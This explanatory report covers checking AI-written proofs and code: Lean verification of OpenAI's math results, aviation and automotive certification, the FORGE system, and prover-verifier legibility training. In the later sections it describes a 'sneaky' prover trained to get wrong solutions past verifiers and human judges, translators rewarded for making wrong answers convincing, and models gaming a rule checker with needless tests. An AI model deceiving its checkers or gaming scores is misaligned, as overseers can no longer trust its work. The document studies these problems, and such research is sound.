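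Computer checking was useful because some of the manuscripts contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three within a day after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

A Lean proof can have the same weakness as the proof about the empty list, because its formal statement may not match the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed the match for these results. Confirming it should be fairly easy for some of them. One manuscript reports a major advance on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The manuscript has 199 pages, but its formal statement has only nine lines and relies on a standard definition of the function. A specialist could check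 those nine lines and accept the result without understanding the argument.

Accepting a result this way is still a form of trust. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a mathematician writes that he believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

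Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a more practical reason to want understanding. He is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these papers could use them for many other things. Software teams similarly need to understand their code to build on it, because a proof that the payment code never charges twice wouldn't tell an engineer how to add a second bank.

A written paper and its Lean proof can contain different arguments, so readers who rely on the paper for understanding and on Lean for correctness can be misled. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT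 returned a Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was still wrong.

They found mismatches between the written proof and the computer-checked Lean version of OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different argument. They say the Lean proof can't confirm that the written proof is correct, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who learned the argument in the paper might therefore not know the argument that the computer checked.

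Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes result but had learned little from the 166-page paper. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Producing results is cheap by comparison. The results in the October release took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results.

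## Certifying generated code under the aviation standard DO-178C

Most software teams can decide how much evidence to keep for a change, but companies that write aircraft software have to satisfy a regulator. They usually do this by following DO-178C, which two aviation standards bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, published in 2011 to replace a 1992 version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it.

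DO-178C predates coding agents, but aircraft makers were already using programs that generate code. The standard therefore has rules on when a team may skip checks on generated code.

### From requirement to test

The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C sets objectives, such as showing that the code matches the design, and more of them apply at the higher levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must cover |
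|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage target |

At Level A, someone other than the author has to verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

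The team links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Here is an invented example for spoilers, the panels on a wing that rise after landing to help the aircraft slow down:

```text
System requirement    The spoilers shall open only after landing.
Software requirement  Open the spoilers if they are armed and either
                      the wheels carry weight or the wheels are spinning.
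Code                  spoilers.c, line 88
Tests                 T1 to T4
```

A reviewer must be able to follow these links in both directions. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts as a certification fault even if it works. If an agent added a sensible rule that closes the spoilers when the pilot opens the throttle, the team would have to write a requirement for it or delete the rule. Few practices in ordinary software development would force anyone to notice the addition.

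Structural coverage helps find such code. The team writes tests from the requirements, runs them and records which parts of the code ran. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program doesn't need the line. This works only if the tests come from the requirements. If an agent instead read the code and wrote a test for every line, it would get full coverage and the extra throttle rule would go unnoticed.

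Closing gaps in test coverage takes time even in a small project. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports that measuring coverage for a drone's software at Level B took careful planning and repeated rounds of testing.

### Four tests out of eight

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone can change the result.

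The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means armed, B means weight on the wheels and C means spinning wheels. Three conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: armed | B: weight | C: spinning | Spoilers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| T2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| T3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| T4 | Yes | No | No | No |

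T1 and T2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A affects the result. T1 and T4 show the same for B, and T3 and T4 for C. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

The saving has a price. Suppose an agent leaves out the parentheses:

```c
/* Required */  if (armed && (weight || spinning))  open_spoilers();
/* Written  */  if (armed && weight || spinning)    open_spoilers();
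```

C groups `&&` before `||`, so the second line opens the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, even if they aren't armed. The wheels are still spinning just after takeoff, so the faulty line would open the spoilers then, which could cause a crash.

The faulty line passes all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC coverage of it. A different set of four would catch the fault, for example one that replaces T2 with "not armed, no weight, spinning". MC/DC limits how many tests a team needs, but somebody still has to compare the line with the requirement.

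### Generators whose output nobody has to review

Aerospace engineers have generated code automatically for decades. In a tool such as SCADE, they draw a model of blocks, signals and states in a language with exact rules, and a generator translates the model into C. The spoiler rule would be an OR block feeding an AND block. The same model always gives the same C code, and the tool's documentation defines what each block means.

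People review and discuss the model and rarely need to open the C file. This resembles the "spec-as-source" approach that Böckeler found in tools for coding agents, except that the source here is a formal diagram instead of English text.

A team can skip reviewing the generated C only if the generator is qualified. Tool qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool can be trusted enough to reduce checks on its output, and a companion standard, DO-330, describes how to do it. The strictest of its five levels applies to a generator that could put an error into Level A software. The generator's developer has to produce requirements, tests and reviews for the generator itself, much as they would for airborne software.

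With a generator qualified to that level, the team no longer has to compare the C code with the model or check it against coding rules, and can do some of the coverage analysis on the model. The team still has to review the model and test the finished program on the aircraft's hardware.

DO-330 requires much less of a tool that only checks code, because such a tool can miss an error but can't introduce one. It is therefore easier to qualify the tools that check a coding agent's code than to qualify the agent itself.

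Qualification is also specific to one version of a tool in one setting. Zietsman sets out the rules for reusing a qualification. If nothing has changed, the qualification stands. If only the setting has changed, the company must show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one. If the tool has changed, the company must analyse the effect and requalify the affected parts.

### Why a language model doesn't fit

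A language model lacks most of what made it possible to qualify SCADE's generator. Its input is ordinary English, which can have several meanings. No fixed rule defines which C program "open the spoilers after landing" should produce, so a tester has nothing exact to compare the output with. The output can also differ between runs with the same prompt.

*Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes other difficulties. A company may not know how the model was trained, how often it makes each kind of mistake or how it reached a result. ELISA concludes that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

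The variable output is probably the easiest of these problems to manage, because a team can generate the code once and keep the file. Making the model fully repeatable wouldn't solve the other problems, since it could still give the same wrong answer every time. Good results on 1,000 prompts also wouldn't guarantee a good result on the next one, though they might for a generator with a few hundred defined blocks. And if the provider replaced its model every few months, the company would have to requalify it each time.

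Certifying code written by a language model is a different problem from certifying AI that runs on the aircraft. When an onboard neural network recognises a runway, nobody can trace its behaviour from requirements to lines of code, and Zietsman's main objection to certifying AI under DO-178C concerns systems like that. A team can read, trace and test C code written by a language model as it would any other C code.

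A company can treat the model as an unqualified tool and verify everything it writes. Aviation companies already do this with compilers, which they normally don't qualify because they test the compiled program. But a compiler translates code the same way for thousands of users, so its faults tend to become known, whereas an agent's mistake in a rule for the spoilers might occur only once.

Under this approach, the agent saves engineers the time needed to write the code, but not to verify it. The rules that let them stop reading SCADE's output therefore require them to examine an agent's output closely.

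### The regulators' positions

EASA has come closest to stating this as policy. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, and that a company relying on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the logic of DO-178C to AI, though a conference paper has no legal force.

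The paper doesn't specify whether people have to do the verification. Its passage on human oversight of AI systems does warn that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and calls for a workable role with training and clear responsibility. Having a reviewer approve 3,000 generated lines in an afternoon would probably not count as a workable role.

EASA's more formal proposals mostly concern AI that works in an aircraft or assists its crew. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules it proposed in November 2025 cover machine learning and leave generative AI for later. Its latest draft guidance (EASA, 2026), open for comment until August 12, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate piece of work for 2024 to 2027.

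The FAA has been less specific. According to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), the agency's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends building on existing safety requirements and introducing AI in small steps. For agent-written code, existing requirements would mean DO-178C. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covered only the agency's own employees and contractors, so it was not a rule on certifying generated code. Its cancellation date was March 23, 2026.

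ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists two forthcoming standards. ED-324, a joint European and American standard for AI in aviation, is due at the end of 2026. ISO 22440, still a draft, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO 22440 bears more directly on coding agents, since ED-324, as Zietsman describes it, deals with the training data and statistical performance of AI systems.

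### Road vehicles

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Whether a software tool needs qualification depends first on whether a fault in it could put an error into the car's software or let one through, and on how likely later steps are to catch that error. If they are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. A coding agent could be exempt on this basis, provided that the later checks are as good as the company says.

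One of those checks is usually for compliance with MISRA, a set of rules for safer C and C++. The rules apply to the text of the code, regardless of who wrote it, and can catch problems that tests miss. The faulty spoiler line, for example, relies on the order in which the language evaluates operators, which MISRA C++ advises against.

Chatbots from early 2025 couldn't follow the MISRA C++ coding rules on request. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code to calculate checksums, which reveal whether data changed in transit. Umer specified that the code must be "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, but a checking program found between 13 and 67 violations in files of 52 to 69 lines.

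The totals are a poor guide to which code was best. DeepSeek had the fewest violations, but its code didn't compile. ChatGPT had 18, but 12 came from a single line of test data. Only one of the 18 broke a mandatory rule in the checksum functions, and ChatGPT fixed it when Umer pointed it out. The test used one prompt per chatbot, and all of the models are now old.

Feeding the results back to the model works better, though it can take many attempts. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had a small open model write code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass the checks that came before the driving simulator. About half of these iterations were for unit tests, and 4.3 were for a code checker that included MISRA rules.

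Kirchner and Knoll didn't tell the model which details of a unit test had failed, to keep it from writing code to fit the test. In the simulator, all three versions stayed roughly 8 to 12 metres behind the other car and kept within the braking limit. Nobody drove a real car with the code, and the study didn't examine whether an engineer could follow it.

### Scoring better than the engineers

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) uses production code from AUMOVIO, a German automotive supplier. Each function has a comment listing the numbers of the requirements it implements. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, looked up the full text of those requirements and gave it to AI models along with related code and diagrams.

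The models then rewrote 822 functions. A program counted how often the new and the original versions broke rules inspired by MISRA and another automotive standard, AUTOSAR. These are the average violations per function for the engineers and two versions of the model Qwen3 32B:

| Author | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
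| Model with the rules in its prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Same model, also trained on selected company code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |

In C, every model that Zinovyeva and colleagues tested scored better than the engineers, whose code was already in production vehicles. The researchers don't believe the models' code was better. The checker looked for patterns in the text, such as a test that a pointer (the address of some data) isn't empty. The models added such tests almost everywhere. Engineers often left a test out because the calling function had already done it, which the checker couldn't detect.

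The unnecessary checks for empty values take up memory and make the code's running time harder to predict. They can also confuse readers, who may wonder when a value that is never empty could be empty. In aircraft software, they would also cause problems with test coverage, because no test that goes through the calling function could reach the branch for an empty value.

The study didn't compile the generated functions, test them or check that they met their requirements. Even so, it shows how a model can score well on a stand-in for a safety standard without writing safer code. A company that used such a score to argue that later checks would catch an agent's errors, as ISO 26262 allows, would be relying on a weak check.

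Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant in their own work for two weeks. It had separate commands to generate, edit and verify code, so that developers could run the rule checks themselves instead of leaving them to the agent. Slightly more developers named "verify" as their most-used command than named either of the others, and they also ran it on human-written code. Only one of the nine said the generated code always conformed to the rules. A sample this small offers a hint at most, but the developers evidently didn't take the good scores as proof.

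### FORGE and the formal models nobody reads

FORGE, a research system described by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), tries to prove facts about how code behaves instead of scoring text patterns. Claude Opus 4.8 writes control software in Java, and FORGE converts the Java into formal models that proof tools check. The developer never has to read those models.

The process has four steps:

1. The developer supplies numbered requirements. Claude writes the Java in five stages, with a review by the developer after each, and records which requirement each part serves.
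2. FORGE extracts a state machine from the Java. This is a list of the system's modes, such as "moving" and "turning", and the events that switch between them.
3. FORGE produces three formal models, and a different tool checks each one. Dafny checks individual switches between modes, FDR4 searches for ways the whole system could get stuck, and Isabelle proves that every mode has something it can do next.
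4. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction that refers to the Java code, such as adding a way out of a mode. Claude revises the code, and the checks run again.

The extraction works only if the Java has a predictable form. FORGE bans several compact ways of writing conditions and functions, requires a name for every condition and puts all the switching in one method. Here is a simplified, invented fragment for a robot that turns when it meets an obstacle:

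```java
boolean obstacleNear = distance < SAFE_DISTANCE;

if (mode == MOVING) {
    if (obstacleNear) { mode = TURNING; }
}
```

The researchers chose these rules to suit their software. The rules might also help people, since a reader can find every exit from "moving" in one place, but the researchers didn't test this.

FORGE was tried on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. Each system had 23 to 81 requirements, and the resulting Java programs were 221 to 618 lines long.

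| Feedback to Claude | Runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| None, first draft only | 30 | 0 |
| Compiler and extraction errors only | 15 | 0 |
| All errors, including failed proofs | 15 | 15 |

With full feedback, Claude needed only two or three drafts. The comparison with the middle row is convincing evidence that the proof tools were responsible for the improvement, at least in getting code to pass those tools' checks.

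The improvement is weaker evidence that the earlier drafts were dangerous. All ten first drafts for the chemical robot failed to compile, so any programmer would have noticed the problem. All ten for the ground robot clashed with the reserved word "clock", though they compiled as Java. In another case, Isabelle rejected an empty final mode that was harmless in the Java code, and Claude had to add an idle step to get the code accepted. Part of the improvement was therefore that the tools could prove things about the code more easily.

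FORGE can also prove that code meets the wrong conditions. It derives the conditions for Dafny from the Java code, so they can repeat mistakes in the code, as with the specifications that models wrote from faulty code. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their link between requirements and code reveals missing implementations but not incorrect ones. An early version generated conditions that were always true, so the researchers strengthened them and added a check for empty proofs.

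No one has qualified the programs that convert the Java into formal models, or proved that the models mean the same as the code. Wei and colleagues describe the results as evidence that an engineer can review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined", and list what certification would still require, including validated requirements and independent review.

### Conformity and understanding

These studies counted violations, iterations and successful proofs, all of which concern conformity. None measured whether engineers understood the generated code. Whether certification also preserves understanding depends on how people produce the evidence.

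The links between requirements and code give a newcomer a good start. Zinovyeva and colleagues show a simplified function that rejects an engine speed below 800 or above 6,000 revolutions per minute. A comment on the function points to a requirement with the same limits, so a reader can tell that they are deliberate. Most of the open-source projects in the specification study have no links this dependable. But the requirement doesn't give the reason for the lower limit of 800, just as the retry code didn't give the reason for its 47 seconds.

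DO-178C also requires designers to give a reason for any requirement they add that doesn't follow from a higher-level one. A limit like the 47 seconds would therefore probably need a written reason.

AI could weaken this system without leaving a gap in the records. ELISA lists two promising uses of AI: working out the purpose of existing code to write its requirements, and generating tests from written descriptions. If a company applied both to the faulty spoiler line, the new requirement would be "open the spoilers if they are armed and the wheels carry weight, or if the wheels are spinning". The requirement, tests and code would all match, but the aircraft could still open its spoilers after takeoff.

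An engineer who knew what arming is for might question that sentence, and DO-178C depends on such engineers more than its tables of objectives suggest. According to Zietsman, evidence must support the claim it is offered for, agree with the other records and survive review by someone who didn't produce it. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can miss the same defect, so a second AI might not be independent enough to do that review.

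The model-based approach may preserve understanding better, because engineers work with the diagram every time they change the system. The spoiler rule is also easiest to judge in the diagram. However, engineers must learn the notation, and they may struggle if a fault requires them to read the generated C.

Published figures on the resources needed to certify agent-written code cover only small parts of the process. FORGE's checks took about 2 to 15 minutes per run, excluding the time Claude spent writing, and Claude produced roughly 250,000 to 500,000 tokens in the runs where the researchers recorded it. Wei and colleagues also had to write the detailed requirements themselves, which they call a substantial effort. None of the studies estimates the cost of fully certifying agent-written code.

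The levels limit that work to software that needs it. Level D has 26 objectives, about a third as many as Level A, and a passenger's film menu might have none. An ordinary company could borrow the idea for its most critical code, for example by asking its agents to name a requirement for every function that handles payments and having a person look at any function for which they can't.

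## Training models to write solutions that are easy to check

Certification adds checks on a coding agent's output without changing the agent. A company that develops models can also train them to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on grade-school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when its solutions also have to be easy to check. They credit the idea to Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which describes a broader "performance tax" on making models safer but doesn't use the phrase "legibility tax".

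The tax arises from how developers train models to solve problems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing encourages the model to explain its steps clearly. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem several times. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

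Models that write code usually learn from a similar reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys this kind of training and recommends basing the reward on the results of running the code whenever possible. With such a reward, a program that passes its tests scores the same whether or not people can understand it.

### One round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues adapted a prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

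The prover has two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover should write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to give the correct ones higher scores. In the first round, the incorrect solutions are simply the prover's ordinary mistakes.
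2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, typically until the sneaky solutions score as high as the helpful ones.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their original state and start the next round.

A trick that works in one round is less likely to work in the next, because the verifier has been trained on examples of it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed on one problem. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 75, an error that a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss.

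Ideally, the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions, a property called completeness. The verifier should also reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, which is called soundness. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. Real models only come close to having these properties, so the researchers measured how hard it was to get a wrong solution past the verifier.

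The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. To test this, researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. When the verifier was a hundredth the size of the prover, the attacks succeeded only in the first round. A verifier a thousandth the size could be beaten until the fifth round.

### Scoring four solutions

Training on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, widens the gap between the scores the verifier gives them. If it scores the correct solution 3.0 and the incorrect one 2.5, the gap of 0.5 makes the verifier's estimated probability that the first is the correct one 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

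The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with those of other solutions to the same problem:

```text
V    the verifier's score for a solution
V'   V minus the average score of the batch

If V' is above 0:   reward = +V'  if the solution fits the role
                    reward = −V'  if it doesn't
Otherwise:          reward = −1
```

Correct solutions fit the helpful role and incorrect ones fit the sneaky role. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, and their average score is 1.0 (the scores are invented):

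| Solution | Correct? | V | V' | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps, answer 45 | Yes | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, answer 75 | No | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Rambling, answer 45 | Yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 × 9 = 36, answer 36 | No | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1 | −1 |

This differs from ordinary training in the third row, where the answer is right but the helpful prover loses a point because the verifier rated the explanation unconvincing. A wrong solution that scored 0.2 above average would lose only 0.2 points, so the rule sometimes rewards a convincing explanation more than a correct answer.

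Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by style without learning to find the mistakes. Under the rule above, by contrast, even a separate model trained to tell the roles apart could hardly do so by the last round.

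The verifier also had to be the right size. Training worked similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used to train them. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover produced nonsense, such as answering "385 dollars" when asked for the age of Shawna's father. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the answers were good but the explanations were hard to follow. The researchers hadn't tuned the training separately for each size, so better settings might have helped.

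If the relative size of the prover and verifier matters, stronger provers may need stronger verifiers. That would be a problem because the verifier stands in for human readers, whose abilities would not grow with the prover's.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To find out whether the solutions were also easier for people to check, the researchers had 75 people judge them. The judges had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions they saw were correct, and they made almost 16,000 judgements. The researchers left out four judges who did no better than chance.

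According to OpenAI, the judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. The difference was largest on problems the model often got wrong, where people most need to be able to check its work.

Judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions with each round. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, and the prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's. The training therefore preserved legibility that ordinary training would have destroyed.

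This is good evidence that what helps a small model can also help people, because the judges benefited even though the verifier never learned from their decisions. As a control, the researchers also rewarded a prover for high verifier scores whether or not its answers were right. That didn't clearly help the judges, but the result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

People in the same pilot also had more trouble with sneaky solutions from later rounds. The ten judges had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. If the finding is real, the method also trains a model to write wrong solutions that people tend to accept. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that look for errors.

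The judges could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves with more time, so the 45-second limit only roughly imitates checking work they couldn't have produced. The experiment can't show whether the training would help with work like OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, whose arguments even specialists struggle to follow.

### What the tax amounted to

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies in the OpenAI experiment at 80% for the model trained only for correctness and 60% for the one trained to be checkable. The legibility tax, meaning the accuracy lost by training for checkability, was therefore 20 percentage points.

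OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. If so, the original model must have solved about 40% of the problems. A team that cared about legibility could gain 20 percentage points over that model without making its solutions harder to judge, but would have to give up the other 20 points that training for correctness alone would add.

Whether 20 points is too much depends on what the model is for. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company with competitors, because its customers could easily switch. He thought a far higher tax could be acceptable for AI systems working on safety research, since they don't have to compete in a market.

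Part of the tax may come from how this experiment was set up. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, and the helpful one got less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because the model was also being trained to give wrong answers. The prover also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas people usually work on scratch paper first and write up the solution afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may be too pessimistic for this reason, and suggest having a second model write up the solution.

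### One model solves, another explains

Kim and Lee tried this at KAIST, a South Korean university. They first trained a model, the solver, solely to get correct answers. They then kept the solver unchanged and trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's rough working into a solution that a small verifier could check.

The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must end with the same answer as the solver. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier again learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

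Kim and Lee used Llama 2, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), for the solver and translator, and a model with 1.5 billion for the verifier. They also ran their own version of the OpenAI game, in which one model does everything. The table gives the share of problems with a correct final answer:

| Experiment | Correctness only | One model, correct and checkable | Solver and translator |
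|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 80% | 60% | Not tested |
| Kim and Lee | 57.0% | 22.3% | 56.9% |

The tax was 34.7 points in their version of the original game and 0.1 points with a separate translator, or about one of the 1,024 test problems.

The comparison probably makes the translator look better than it should. In the ordinary game, the model had to write its explanation without doing any scratch work first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped training in the ordinary game after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, but trained the translator for eight. The translator preserves the solver's accuracy almost by design, since it only has to repeat the solver's answer.

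Some of the tax also remains, because a second model now has to write a translation for every problem. Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a translation took as much computing as the solution, the tax would be 100% by that measure. That might still be better than getting twice as many problems wrong.

### What the translation leaves out

Kim and Lee report that 99.8% of the translations were faithful, but they counted a translation as faithful if it had the same final answer as the solver. They instructed the translator to keep the solver's reasoning and gave it the answer to print at the end, but the reward depended only on the answer.

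One of their own examples shows how little this guarantees. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the two translators wrote essentially this:

```text
Faithful:  Yesterday: 42.   Today: 3 × 42 = 126.   Answer: 168
Sneaky:    Yesterday: 42.   Today: 3 × 42 = 126.   Answer: 126
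```

The faithful translation leaves out the addition, the step that produces the answer. The untrained translator included it, but in a much longer text. Both versions contain the same correct steps, so a reader has to do the addition to find out which answer is right. That takes a few seconds in a problem this small, but in a long proof or a large program, the missing step could be the only hard part.

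This is only one example, and a good verifier should penalise gaps like this. Kim and Lee say that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test them on people. Their accuracy figures show that a translator can keep the solver's answers, but the only evidence that it makes the solutions easier to check is a few samples.

A translator may also make wrong answers look better. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to write up those answers too. In their proof, Kim and Lee note that when the solver is wrong, both translators are trying to get an incorrect answer past the verifier. Their reward subtracts points when the verifier rates a faithful translation of a wrong answer highly. But with four translations per problem, as in their experiment, a convincing one loses at most about 1.7 points, while an unconvincing one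 loses 2. So the translator still had an incentive to make wrong answers look at least fairly convincing.

Separating the solver from the translator also means people read an explanation by a model that didn't solve the problem. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where a valid argument supports the answer no matter which model wrote it. But it may matter a lot for a design decision, because the translator could give a persuasive reason that played no part in the solver's choice.

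### What helps a small model

The judging experiment used easy problems with short solutions. On harder problems, small models and people may need different things from a solution. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 solutions by 12 open models to problems in mathematics, science and logic. They showed weaker models gradually more of each solution, starting from the beginning, and recorded how often those models could finish the problem correctly. A model gets a high score if the early parts of its solutions already help the weaker models.

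GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, solving 81% of the problems, but it ranked second to last in how much it helped weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and solved 70%. Across all 12, more accurate models tended to help weaker models slightly less. This looks like a legibility tax in models that nobody had trained to be legible, though Kimi-K2-Thinking did fairly well on both measures.

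Longer solutions tended to help the weaker models more. The model that ranked second on this measure averaged 5,716 tokens per solution, or very roughly 4,300 words. A person would need about 15 minutes to read that, and might find a one-page solution more helpful. The researchers did not test human readers, and they caution that legibility for people could differ.

They also asked weaker models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. On mathematics, the weaker models judged more accurately when the solutions came from models that had scored well on the first test. On graduate-level science, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the solutions. Their explanation is that a weak model can check a calculation step by step, but can't use the solution to work out a scientific fact it doesn't know.

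A small verifier could check that 47 is less than 50, but not that a bank closes idle sessions after 50 seconds. Engineering involves a lot of facts like the second.

### From arithmetic to code

Kirchner and colleagues hoped to extend their method to code. No published experiment seems to have trained a coding model in a prover-verifier game and then tested whether people understood its code better.

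The first difficulty is deciding which solutions are correct. Arithmetic problems have one known answer, so a program can compare the model's answer with it. For code, training would have to rely on tests. The payment loop from the section on specifications, for example, charges customers twice if the bank's reply gets lost. If no test simulates a lost reply, the loop counts as correct. The verifier would then learn to give it a high score, and the helpful prover would be rewarded for making the faulty loop look convincing.

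Code also has many acceptable designs. The payment system could keep its connection to the bank open or open a new one each time, and both versions would pass. The training data would label both as correct, so the verifier couldn't learn from it which design was better or what would be a good reason for choosing one.

Training can also reward the prover for false explanations. Suppose the prover writes a working retry function and adds a comment saying that the bank requires a maximum wait of 47 seconds. The comment is false, since the bank only closes sessions after 50 seconds, but the function passes its tests and counts as correct. If the comment makes the code look more trustworthy to the small verifier, the prover earns a higher reward.

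One way to rule out persuasion is to replace the small model with a proof checker. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a model on code this way, accepting a program only if the checker can confirm that it meets a formal specification. Confident comments don't affect a proof checker's result, but it also doesn't need clear names or well-explained steps. The small verifier may have been useful to people partly because it had trouble with muddled solutions.

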